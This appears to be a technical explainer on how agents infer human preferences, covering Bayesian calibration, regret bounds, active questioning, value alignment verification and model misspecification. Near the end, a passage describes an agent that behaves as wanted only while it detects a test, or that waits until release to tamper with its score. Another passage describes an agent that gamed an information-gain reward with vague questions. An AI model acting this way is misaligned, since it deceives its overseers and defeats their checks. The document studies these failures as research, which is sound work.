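A bad agent can pass even the full test. If an agent ignored the choices and always returned its prior, the plot would be flat, because the true weights come from the prior too. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the test's sensitivity depends on the quantity that researchers rank. For example, they could rank the sets of weights by how well each explains the traveller's choices. The true weights would tend to rank above samples from the prior, so the plot would not be flat and the agent would fail.

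Researchers still use the test. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) applied it to a physics problem with 200 simulated cases and found that the posteriors were slightly too narrow.

A simpler check is to count how often the true value falls inside an interval that should contain it 90% of the time. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for rewards on 100 random grids of 64 squares. The agent saw five demonstrations of five steps each, so it learned nothing directly about most of the squares. They compared ValueWalk, a slow but accurate method, with their own faster method, QVIRL, and an earlier fast method, AVRIL. They also scored an agent that acted on each method's average estimate, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the best possible.

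| Method | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | Score for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL's intervals were much too narrow. It keeps only a single estimate of how good each action is, so it understates its uncertainty about the rewards. Overconfidence was probably not the only reason for its poor score, because its estimates also stayed too close to the prior. But the score rose to 37 when the agent planned for the worst 10% of cases in AVRIL's posterior instead of the average.

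### Bounding the loss

Uncertainty about someone's values matters only if it could lead to a bad decision. If every plausible set of values favours the same flight, the agent can book it without knowing which set is right. Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore uses the posterior to estimate how much an agent might lose by acting now.

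Their method draws many reward functions from the posterior. For each one, R, it calculates the regret the agent would have if R were the true reward function:

regret under R = (best achievable reward under R) − (reward of the agent's plan under R)

It then sorts the results and takes a high one, such as the value 95% of the way up the list. A limited number of samples could make this figure too low by chance, so Brown and Niekum go slightly further up. With 1,000 samples, they would take the 961st value instead of the 950th.

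Suppose the agent has seen three choices of X and plans to book X next time. Under the price-minded reward function, its regret is 0. Under the duration-minded one, it is −0.2 − (−0.8) = 0.6. With enough samples, about 97% of the regrets in the list are 0 and the rest are 0.6, so the 95% bound is 0 and the 99% bound is 0.6. A fourth choice of X would lower the 99% bound to 0.

The 95% bound would still be 0 if the remaining 3% of cases were catastrophic. It limits how often the loss is large, but not how large it can be in the cases beyond the chosen percentage. This hardly matters for a cheap flight, but the percentage would need to be very high for a robot that lifts patients out of bed, one of Brown and Niekum's examples.

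One test of the method used 200 random grids with eight kinds of terrain and known true rewards. The 95% bound was at least as large as the true regret on 98% of the grids, and the 99% bound was on all of them. The 95% bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An older method would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee a bound of 0.94. The older method relies on estimates of how often the person visits each kind of terrain, while the newer one assumes a model of how the person behaves and can use every action as evidence about their values.

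The difference also matters when an agent chooses between plans. In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum gave the agent one demonstration of a car changing lanes at random while avoiding collisions. They then calculated bounds for three ways of driving.

| Driving style | Average collisions | Posterior bound (95%) | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
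| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound covers every possible reward function, however unlikely, including one that depends only on lanes. It ranks the safe driver last because this driver's use of the lanes differs most from the demonstration. The posterior bound ranks the three drivers correctly because someone who cared only about lanes would be unlikely to avoid every collision, as the demonstrator did.

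### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

An agent can use such a bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first put regret on a common scale:

normalised regret = (best reward − agent's reward) / (best reward − reward of random behaviour)

Normalised regret is 0 for perfect behaviour and 1 for behaviour no better than random, so a person can set a limit without knowing the units of reward. After each demonstration, the agent updates its posterior and makes the best plan for the most probable reward function. It then calculates the plan's normalised regret under many sampled reward functions. If the 95% bound on this regret is within the limit, the agent stops. Otherwise, it asks for another demonstration.

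Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in four simulated tasks: crossing a grid, driving, landing a spacecraft and guiding a robot around lava. Under one of the simpler rules, the agent stops when its plan has stayed the same for several demonstrations. Under the other, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its plan matches them. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could check whether the agent had learned enough when it stopped.

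They scored each rule with F1, which falls both when the agent stops too early and when it continues unnecessarily. In the grid and driving tasks, the new rule scored close to the maximum of 1 for every limit from 0.1 to 0.5. It was about as accurate as setting demonstrations aside but needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations. Waiting for the plan to settle needed slightly fewer than the new rule in these tasks but was much less accurate. A plan can stay the same just because several demonstrations in a row contain the same information.

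The demonstrations in these tests were perfect. When Trinh and colleagues added mistakes, the false positive rate, which measures how often the agent wrongly decides it has learned enough, stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were faulty. Overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were faulty.

Eleven people then taught the agent two of the tasks, with the limit set at 0.3. Under the new rule, teaching stopped after they had demonstrated what to do in 22% of the situations in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% under the other rules. Participants gave the resulting behaviour slightly higher ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agent needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from these people than from simulated ones. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose informative examples, whereas the simulation picked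 situations at random.

An agent that uses this kind of rule might keep asking without ever becoming sure enough to stop. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, until some plan is safe enough, another demonstration in at least one situation is expected to be informative. But the guaranteed information is tiny in large tasks, because it shrinks as the number of situations grows and shrinks roughly with the fifth power of the number of actions.

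### Accuracy after each choice

Simulated people can also show how quickly an agent's predictions improve. *From Weights to Words*, published in July 2026, plotted accuracy after each of 20 choices between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. Options differed on ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for films and privacy for dilemmas. Each simulated participant cared strongly about two or three of these dimensions and chose according to a Boltzmann rule with β = 2.

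Some participants also gave verbal feedback. After each choice, the system displayed three inferences in words, such as "You aren't into action intensity". Depending on the group, participants could either keep or remove each inference, or correct it on a five-step scale. The simulated ones answered according to their true weights, with a 10% chance of a slip on each inference. The system then looked for the weights θ that minimise

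−log P(choices, given θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and θ̄ summarises the feedback. The λ term pulls the weights towards zero, and the μ term pulls them towards what the participant said. Together they act as a prior, so feedback should help most when there are few choices to go on.

In the plots for both simulated and real participants, feedback gave the system a clear lead after the first few choices, and the lead narrowed as choices accumulated. The table shows how many percentage points feedback added to accuracy after all 20 choices. The researchers first analysed the real participants with the values of λ and μ used in the simulation, then with settings tuned on other participants.

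| Task and type of feedback | Simulated | Real, same settings | Real, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +3.7 | +1.8 | +4.5 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +5.7 | +1.1 | +2.3 |
| Films, keep or remove | +1.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Films, five-step scale | +1.2 | +0.5 | +2.6 |

With the same settings, the simulation overestimated the benefit every time, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant among real participants. The researchers suggest that real people may consistently overstate or understate how much they care about certain dimensions. The simulated participants made only random errors, which tend to average out.

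Even with feedback, the system predicted only 62% to 64% of the simulated participants' choices. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because their choices were partly random.

Approval from the real participants was a poor guide to accuracy. Keeping or removing inferences about films did not improve predictions, but people clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes. An agent should therefore not become much more confident just because someone likes its description of them.

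### How well language models judge their own confidence

Language models can report a confidence without calculating a posterior, so researchers have to check whether that confidence matches the evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked this for the two flight assistants whose internal beliefs they had examined. A model with the right level of confidence should be unsure in the same cases as the Bayesian Assistant.

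Both models put more probability on their top choice of flight than the Bayesian Assistant put on its own. The model trained on the Assistant's recommendations was better at identifying difficult cases. Its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with the Assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the model trained on right answers. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. When the other model disagreed, it gave them 48% and 26%.

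*BayesBench* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to other tasks. It gives a language model multiple-choice questions as evidence accumulates and measures the model's confidence by the probability it assigns to each answer. Where an exact posterior exists, the benchmark compares these probabilities with it. The benchmark can also present the same evidence all at once or over a conversation, to separate errors of inference from errors caused by the model's own earlier replies.

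With real users, researchers can check only predictions of behaviour. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) had two small language models predict which comments Luxembourgish users would like. Without further training, both were overconfident, and a simple statistical method beat them on accuracy and calibration. The larger model was more accurate but had a higher calibration error.

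An agent also has to behave differently when it is unsure. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether eight language models adjusted their conversational strategy to how reliable a user's stated preference was at the time. The models' scores for choosing a suitable strategy fell by more than 35 percentage points once the preference became uncertain or the user revised it.

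### What the guarantees assume

Three choices of X justify 97% confidence only if half of all travellers care about price and they choose with β = 2. If just one traveller in ten cares about price, the correct figure is 80%. If half care about price but travellers choose more carelessly, with β = 0.5, it is 71%. An agent with the original assumptions would still report 97% in both cases.

Simulation-based calibration will not reveal this if the simulated travellers behave as the agent assumes. Talts and colleagues say that their test checks the computation and cannot show that the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

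The bounds on regret depend on the same assumptions. In one test, Brown and Niekum simulated people who took a random action 20% of the time. When the agent assumed these people were nearly perfect, with a β of 50, its bounds were often lower than the true regret. When it assumed a β above 1 and no higher than 10, its bounds were highly accurate.

More observations will usually correct a wrong prior, as long as the prior didn't rule out the truth, because the evidence eventually outweighs it. But more observations can also make an agent with a false human model more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a traveller who cares only about duration always takes the first flight on the list, and X is always listed first. After ten bookings, the agent will be more than 99.999% sure that this traveller cares about price.

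## How to choose the few questions that reveal most

An agent that can choose which two flights to offer a traveller should choose the pair it will learn most from. To find that pair, researchers calculate how much uncertainty about the traveller's preferences each possible pair is likely to remove.

### Information gain

Researchers measure uncertainty in bits. If the agent gives probability p to "price-minded" and 1 − p to "duration-minded", its uncertainty, called entropy, is

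H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If an agent assigns probability p to one of two possibilities, the entropy of its belief is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the agent is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer.

The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the traveller's type. If it offers flights X and Y, either choice makes the agent 77% sure of one type, which leaves 0.78 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 bits. The table compares this with the gain from other pairs, keeping β = 2.

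| Flights offered (price, duration) | Price-minded traveller picks the first | Duration-minded traveller picks the first | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.2) | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.22 bits |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 bits |
| (0.2, 0.2) or (0.3, 0.8) | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.04 bits |
| (0.2, 0.2) or (0.8, 0.8) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 bits |

The pair (0, 1) and (1, 0) is more than twice as informative as X and Y because the flights differ more, so the traveller makes fewer slips. If the traveller picks the cheap flight from this pair twice, the agent is 98% sure that they care about price. Three choices between X and Y made it only 97% sure. In the last row, one flight is better on both counts by the same amount. Both types of traveller prefer it equally strongly, so the agent learns nothing from the choice.

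The agent should not simply ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict, because the answer may depend only on chance. If the agent offered two identical flights, the traveller would be equally likely to choose either, and the choice would reveal nothing about their values.

The gain also depends on what the agent already knows. After the traveller has chosen X three times, offering X and Y again has an expected gain of only 0.02 bits. If the agent's next task is to book one of those two flights, asking again is useless because the agent would book X whatever the answer. Even if the traveller chose Y, the agent would still be 92% sure that the traveller cares about price.

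M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, therefore value a question by how much it improves the outcome:

value of a question = (expected reward of the best action after the answer) − (expected reward of the best action now)

Before any choices, the agent expects a reward of −0.5 whether it books X or Y. After one answer about this pair, it expects −0.34, so the question is worth 0.16. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

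A question that doesn't affect today's booking may still help with a later one. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) tests web agents on simulated users with 27 attributes each, and hides 40% to 60% of the useful ones from the agent at the start. In a typical task, the agent picks from flights that differ in seat, layover and price. Because the researchers know the whole profile, they can calculate exactly what the agent would have gained from asking about an attribute.

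### Adaptive questioning with language models

The agent needed a list of possible values and a human model to calculate the information gain for the traveller. Such a list seems very hard to write for political opinions. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by having a language model predict how a person would answer questions they haven't been asked yet. It treats uncertainty about the person as uncertainty about these missing answers.

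They first trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the past answers of many people. They joined each person's questions and answers in random order into one long text, and the model learned to predict each answer from the ones before it. With a new person, the system chooses each question as follows.

1. For every candidate question, the model predicts the possible answers and how likely they are.
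2. The system adds each simulated answer to the person's record and measures how uncertain the model would then be about a set of target answers.
3. It asks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

This method is greedy, meaning it considers only the next question. A slower version simulates several further rounds, because some questions are useful mainly for the follow-ups they make possible. For example, if a student gets a problem about dividing decimals wrong, separate questions on division and decimals can show which one the student is bad at. Wang and colleagues proved that if questions have diminishing returns, the greedy method provides at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information that the best possible set of questions would provide. This guarantee applies to information as the model measures it, so it is of little use if the model predicts people badly.

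The researchers tested the system on political surveys, on mathematics exercises from a tutoring platform, and on a version of the game Twenty Questions with 800 hidden objects. In each of 10,000 trials, the system chose from 20 candidate questions and then predicted five target answers. Its predictions were more accurate than those of both an untrained model asking random questions and a trained model asking the questions most similar to the targets. Its confidence was also well calibrated.

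Choosing the questions helped most with unusual people. When fewer than 30% of people gave the target answer, the improvement over random questions was more than ten times the average in the mathematics and Twenty Questions tests, and five times the average in the surveys. This makes sense, because the model can guess a typical answer without asking anything.

With an untrained model, choosing questions by information gain reduced accuracy on the rare answers in Twenty Questions by almost 15% compared with asking at random. The calculation relies on the model's own predictions, so a model with poor predictions will probably choose poor questions. Training on past answers may not be the only remedy. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive the necessary probabilities from a language model's ordinary predictions, and reports substantial gains on Twenty Questions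 and on inferring users' preferences.

### Learning to ask by practising on simulated users

An agent can also learn to ask good questions by trial and error, without calculating information gain. M R and colleagues trained an assistant this way, using simulated users who each wanted a particular picture. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into details, and hid between 1 and 15 of them. A language model turned the remaining details into a short request. The simulated user, another language model, had the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked.

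The assistant asked one question for each hidden detail and then wrote a description of the picture. A third model checked which hidden details the description included, and the assistant's reward was the share included. The assistant attempted each request 32 times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above average. Details that are easy to guess appear in most attempts, so they have little effect on which attempts score above average.

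Training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so it had learned to ask better questions, not to guess better. When it could decide how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered less. The researchers also trained a version on impatient users, who could stop answering at any point. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained on patient users.

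M R and colleagues then asked 76 people to describe a photograph so that the assistant could recreate it. People could stop whenever they liked, and on average they answered 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one. The trained assistant's pictures improved by 0.016 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the untrained assistant's by 0.0085, so both improvements were small. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total, though they finished sooner. Everyone could see the photograph throughout, which made the questions easier to answer than questions about what they wanted from life or from a flight.

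A simulated user that volunteers too much can teach an agent to ask vague questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for information gain, and it learned to ask whether the user would like to provide any additional information. The simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The agent received high rewards in training but did badly on harder tasks that required precise questions, where its conversations became repetitive and made little progress. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user.

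In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train the agent on examples of good questions instead of by trial and error. They start with a complete profile of someone's taste in films and remove one piece at a time, from the most specific to the most general. For each piece, a large language model writes a question that would recover it. A smaller model then learns to produce that question from what is left of the profile. Since the general facts were removed last, the smaller model learns to ask about them first, starting with genres before directors.

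### Correcting the agent only when it errs

Asking questions takes up the person's time, even when the agent would have acted correctly anyway. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that gets help only after a mistake. The agent performs a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has its own known reward, such as for parking the car, but the person also has lasting values that apply to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours. If the agent's plan is worse than the person's best plan by more than a tolerance ε, the person shows it what they would have done.

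The agent tracks every set of values that still fits the corrections. It encloses them in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and acts as though the values at the centre, c, were correct. When it makes a mistake, let x be the features of the agent's plan, x* the features of the person's plan, R the weights for the task, and θ the person's true values. A dot between two quantities means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

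(θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε, because the person's plan is better by more than ε

(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0, because the agent's plan looked at least as good to it

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε

The true values must therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With two features, each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's area by at least 15%. The cuts never remove values very close to the true ones, so the ellipsoid can't keep shrinking forever, and the agent can't keep making mistakes. With d features, suitably scaled, Amin and colleagues proved that

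number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

With two features and a tolerance of 0.1, this allows at most 48 mistakes, regardless of the number or order of tasks. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raises the limit to 76. For any method, the worst-case number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the tolerance, because an adversary can keep choosing tasks on which the agent can only guess.

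An agent that can choose its own tasks learns much faster. For each situation, it can offer the person a choice between staying there with a known bonus and moving to a reference situation worth 0. The decision shows whether the person's own reward for the situation plus the bonus is above or below 0. The agent adjusts the bonus each time to halve the range of possible rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, it knows each one to within 0.004 after eight demonstrations, because each demonstration covers all the situations at once. Because the bonus is in known units, the agent also learns how much the person cares, which it could not learn from choices between flights alone.

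An agent that makes few mistakes may still know little about the person's values. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first correction and never err again, without learning anything more. The limit on mistakes also assumes that the person notices every serious mistake and demonstrates the best plan perfectly. Amin and colleagues suggest that a mistake the person doesn't notice shouldn't count. This seems reasonable for clumsy parking, but less so for harm discovered years later.

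### A short test of an agent's values

A person can also question an agent that has already been trained. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this to a driving test in *Value Alignment Verification*. They want a short set of questions that can check whether any agent's values match a particular person's. The test has to show whether the agent would act as the person wants, but it doesn't have to reveal the agent's exact reward function.

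Suppose the person has weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration, as in the scoring example. They prefer flight W, with price 0.3 and duration 0.9, to flight V, with price 0.6 and duration 0.4. An agent with weights w has the same preference only if

w · (features of W − features of V) > 0

which works out as

−0.3 × (weight on price) + 0.5 × (weight on duration) > 0

If we plot the two weights on a graph, the points where this sum is 0 form a straight line through the origin. The line cuts the possible weights in half, and only agents whose weights fall on one side agree with the person. Each further preference makes another cut. The table shows three of this person's preferences and what each requires of an agent that dislikes both high prices and long flights.

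| Preference (price, duration) | What the agent's weights must satisfy |
|---|---|
| W (0.3, 0.9) over V (0.6, 0.4) | Price matters more than 1.67 times as much as duration |
| T (0.5, 0.2) over U (0.4, 0.5) | Price matters less than 3 times as much as duration |
| X (0.2, 0.8) over Y (0.8, 0.2) | Price matters more than duration |

The question about X and Y is redundant because any agent that passes the other two will also pass it. Redundancy is harder to spot with many features and hundreds of questions, so Brown and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum within given limits. They remove one cut and check whether any weights allowed by the remaining cuts would violate it. If none would, they permanently drop the question before testing the next.

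The skewed estimate from the scoring example, in which price matters only 1.3 times as much as duration, fails the test made up of the two remaining questions, as it should. The scaled estimate, which has the right ratio of 2, passes. An agent with a ratio of 2.9 would also pass. It would choose correctly from all three pairs in the table, but it could choose wrongly from others.

Brown and colleagues cover a whole environment by making a cut for each wrong action in each situation. Each cut requires the agent to prefer the features that follow from the person's best action to those that follow from the wrong one. They proved that any agent whose weights satisfy every cut will act optimally for the person throughout the environment. Two questions were enough on a small grid representing an island, where the agent had to reach a goal without entering the water. One checked that the agent would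 rather go to the goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

This guarantee holds only for rational agents, which always choose what is best according to their own reward function. That function must also be a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. Rationality lets a tester predict an agent's behaviour everywhere from a few answers. Brown and colleagues proved that without it, no finite number of observed actions can establish a perfect match. For example, an agent that picks between a right and a wrong action at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten in a row right. More observations make an unbroken run of right actions less likely but never impossible.

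For rational agents, Brown and colleagues also designed a test that covers every environment with the same situations and the same true reward function. It rescales rewards so that the worst situation is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Suppose the person values some situation at 0.6. The tester checks that the agent would rather stay there than accept a gamble with a 55% chance of the best situation and a 45% chance of the worst, but would accept the gamble if the chance of the best were 65%. An agent that passes both checks must value the situation between 0.55 and 0.65. Brown and colleagues count this as two questions, but each one covers the agent's choice in every situation, so the test could be very long in practice.

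### Testing the tests

Brown and colleagues tried several kinds of test on random grids, using agents whose reward functions they knew. When they asked an agent for its reward weights, or for its preferences between routes, they never misjudged it. When they only observed its actions in selected situations, they sometimes passed an agent that should have failed. The most accurate of the action-based tests, which used whole routes chosen to be informative, was nearly perfect.

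In a driving simulation, researchers built the test from the answers of a simulated person with hidden true weights. They asked this person up to 100 questions, then dropped the redundant ones and those where the two options were nearly equal. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one needed only six questions. Collecting more than 50 answers made little further difference.

The researchers also ran a small pilot study using their own preferences as drivers, and the best test was 72% accurate. This figure is hard to interpret because they did not know their own true weights. They counted a reward function as correct if the drive it produced looked reasonable, which they call "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a reasonable driver would rarely reach. With the simulated person, they could compare each agent's answers with the true weights on more than 1,000 questions.

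Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the method from scratch and tested it on grids. They also tested it with a wider choice of actions and with reward functions that were not simple weighted sums. The tests remained accurate, wrongly passing or failing few agents. This is good evidence that the method works on small simulated problems, including some that the original guarantee doesn't cover.

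### What a passed test does not cover

A test can't check an agent's weight on a feature unless the options in at least one question differ on that feature. Suppose the agent also has a weight on the number of stops, but the two flights in every question have the same number. That weight is then always multiplied by a difference of 0, so it never affects the agent's choice. An agent that strongly prefers more stops would pass, as long as its weights on price and duration were right.

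*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) describes a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs, but no dog ever appears alone. The car might have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. All four rules fit the recordings. A car that doesn't stop for a stray dog would pass a test that used only these scenes.

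Mahmud and colleagues suggest checking the agent's explanations as well as its behaviour. If the explanation shows that the car gives a lot of weight to "pedestrian with dogs" and very little to "dogs", a person can spot the problem without thinking of a stray dog. In five small simulated tasks, feedback on such explanations helped agents predict rewards more accurately in unfamiliar situations. These explanations were calculated from the agent's reward function, so they reflected what it had learned, which may not be true of explanations that a language model writes about itself.

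A test of stated preferences also assumes that an agent's answers and actions come from the same reward function. Language models can break this assumption, as the role-playing models did in the Trust Game. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a way to describe the problem mathematically. It represents an agent's behaviour as

π(action | history, z)

where z is any other information the agent has when it acts. If z includes signs that a test is under way, an agent could answer as the person wants until the test is over, just as an agent with the wrong goal could wait until its release to tamper with its score. Adding more questions of the same kind would not expose it.

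## What goes wrong when the assumed link between values and behaviour is false

Suppose a website always lists the cheap, slow flight X first, and a traveller picks the first flight 80% of the time, whatever they value. The traveller will choose X three times in a row with probability 0.8³, or 51%. After seeing these three choices, an agent that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 2 will be 97% sure that the traveller cares about price. But a traveller who cares only about duration would choose X just as often, so the agent should still be only 50% sure.

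Researchers call this difference between the assumed human model and real behaviour misspecification. Of 1,000 such travellers, about 512 will choose X three times, and the agent will be confidently wrong about half of those 512. When travellers behaved as the agent assumed, it was wrong about fewer than 3% of those who chose X three times.

Checking the agent's predictions would not expose the mistake. Once the agent has decided that the traveller cares about price, it expects them to choose X 77% of the time, which is close to the actual 80%. Shuffling the list would stop the choices from favouring X, but a quarter of these travellers would still choose the same flight three times in a row by chance, and the agent would be 97% sure of what each of them values. To avoid the mistake, someone has to think of including the order of the list in the agent's human model.

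### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

An agent might try to infer a person's mistakes along with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both, even when the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. In their setup, the agent only has to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into actions.

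Any reward function will fit the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Here are three explanations for why a traveller always chooses X over the expensive flight Y.

| What the traveller wants | How the traveller chooses | What a helpful agent should book |
|---|---|---|
| Low prices | Picks the best option | X |
| High prices | Picks the worst option | Y |
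| Nothing in particular | Picks X out of habit | Either |

Watching the traveller in new situations may not help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever they do next. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, compares this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data could change the theories' relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because either can be used to make predictions. The choice between explanations of the traveller's behaviour does matter to an agent that has to book them a flight.

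People usually dismiss absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this preference doesn't help us infer values from behaviour. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

1. Every explanation contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, since a computer can run the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
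2. Some absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that. "Wants nothing and does this out of habit" takes only the behaviour and a little extra code.
3. A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to describe the person's mistakes in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

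Suppose the behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, the habit explanation takes 1,020 and the sensible one takes 1,200. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so the habit explanation starts out 2¹⁸⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. Both predict the same behaviour, so no observation will change that ratio.

Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its opposite would be almost as short. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner minimises reward instead of maximising it, the behaviour stays the same. An agent that adopted this explanation would try to give the person the worst possible outcome.

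The claim that sensible explanations are longer is plausible but unproven. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, so an explanation also has to specify whose judgement it follows. The argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one where the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can also express the absurd explanations briefly.

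Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't come from observation alone. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Without any, the agent can't rule out a very bad result. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the agent does, its regret could be at least half the largest regret possible.

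### How a simulation hides the problem

When researchers write a simulated person, they specify its values separately from its mistakes. A program that gives price a weight of −1 and picks the highest-scoring flight makes the same bookings as one that gives price a weight of +1 and picks the lowest-scoring flight, but "likes low prices" is correct only for the first program.

Researchers nearly always simulate people who choose better options more often than worse ones. An agent trained on these people learns to assume that everyone chooses this way, which is a normative assumption taken from the researcher. The agent can score almost perfectly on new people from the same simulator even if the researcher's division between values and mistakes is wrong for real people.

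Estimating values from behaviour requires some assumption about how the two are linked, and a simulator at least makes that assumption explicit. Other researchers can read the code and object, for instance, that it treats loss aversion as a mistake when it should treat it as one of the person's values.

### Whether a small mistake in the model matters

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong estimate of a person's values or a very wrong one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that either can happen.

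Their bad case works roughly like this. A thermostat dial runs from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot). Someone who likes the cold usually chooses low settings but is oddly fond of a tiny range of settings at the hot end. If the agent sees only one choice and it falls in that range, the agent will conclude the person likes heat. This estimate is as wrong as it could be, even if the range is so narrow that the agent's model of the person is almost perfect overall.

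Hong and colleagues proved that such a person exists for any set of observations, as long as actions can vary continuously. But the person's quirk has to exactly match the actions the agent happened to see, which they think is unlikely in practice.

They also found a condition under which small mistakes stay small:

expected squared error in the estimate ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction

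The condition, called strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the person's values, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by c. Each action is then most likely under a single set of values. If the condition holds, halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

The traveller who follows the list breaks this condition, because their chance of choosing X is the same whatever they value. Ordinary behaviour can break it too. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where going up is best if an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Someone who goes up could therefore have a low or high value for that reward.

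The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues used the error in the discount factor γ to derive a limit on the divergence. With four possible actions, rewards no larger than 1, an assumed γ of 0.9 and a true γ of 0.8, the limit is 40, so a model can be within it and still be almost completely wrong about what the person will do.

Their experiments were more encouraging. On small grids, simulated people chose between a nearby stop worth 1 and a distant goal worth 3, with lava in between. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. The agent estimated the value of the goal on the assumption that people had neither bias. Its error grew with the strength of the bias, but small differences in behaviour led only to small errors.

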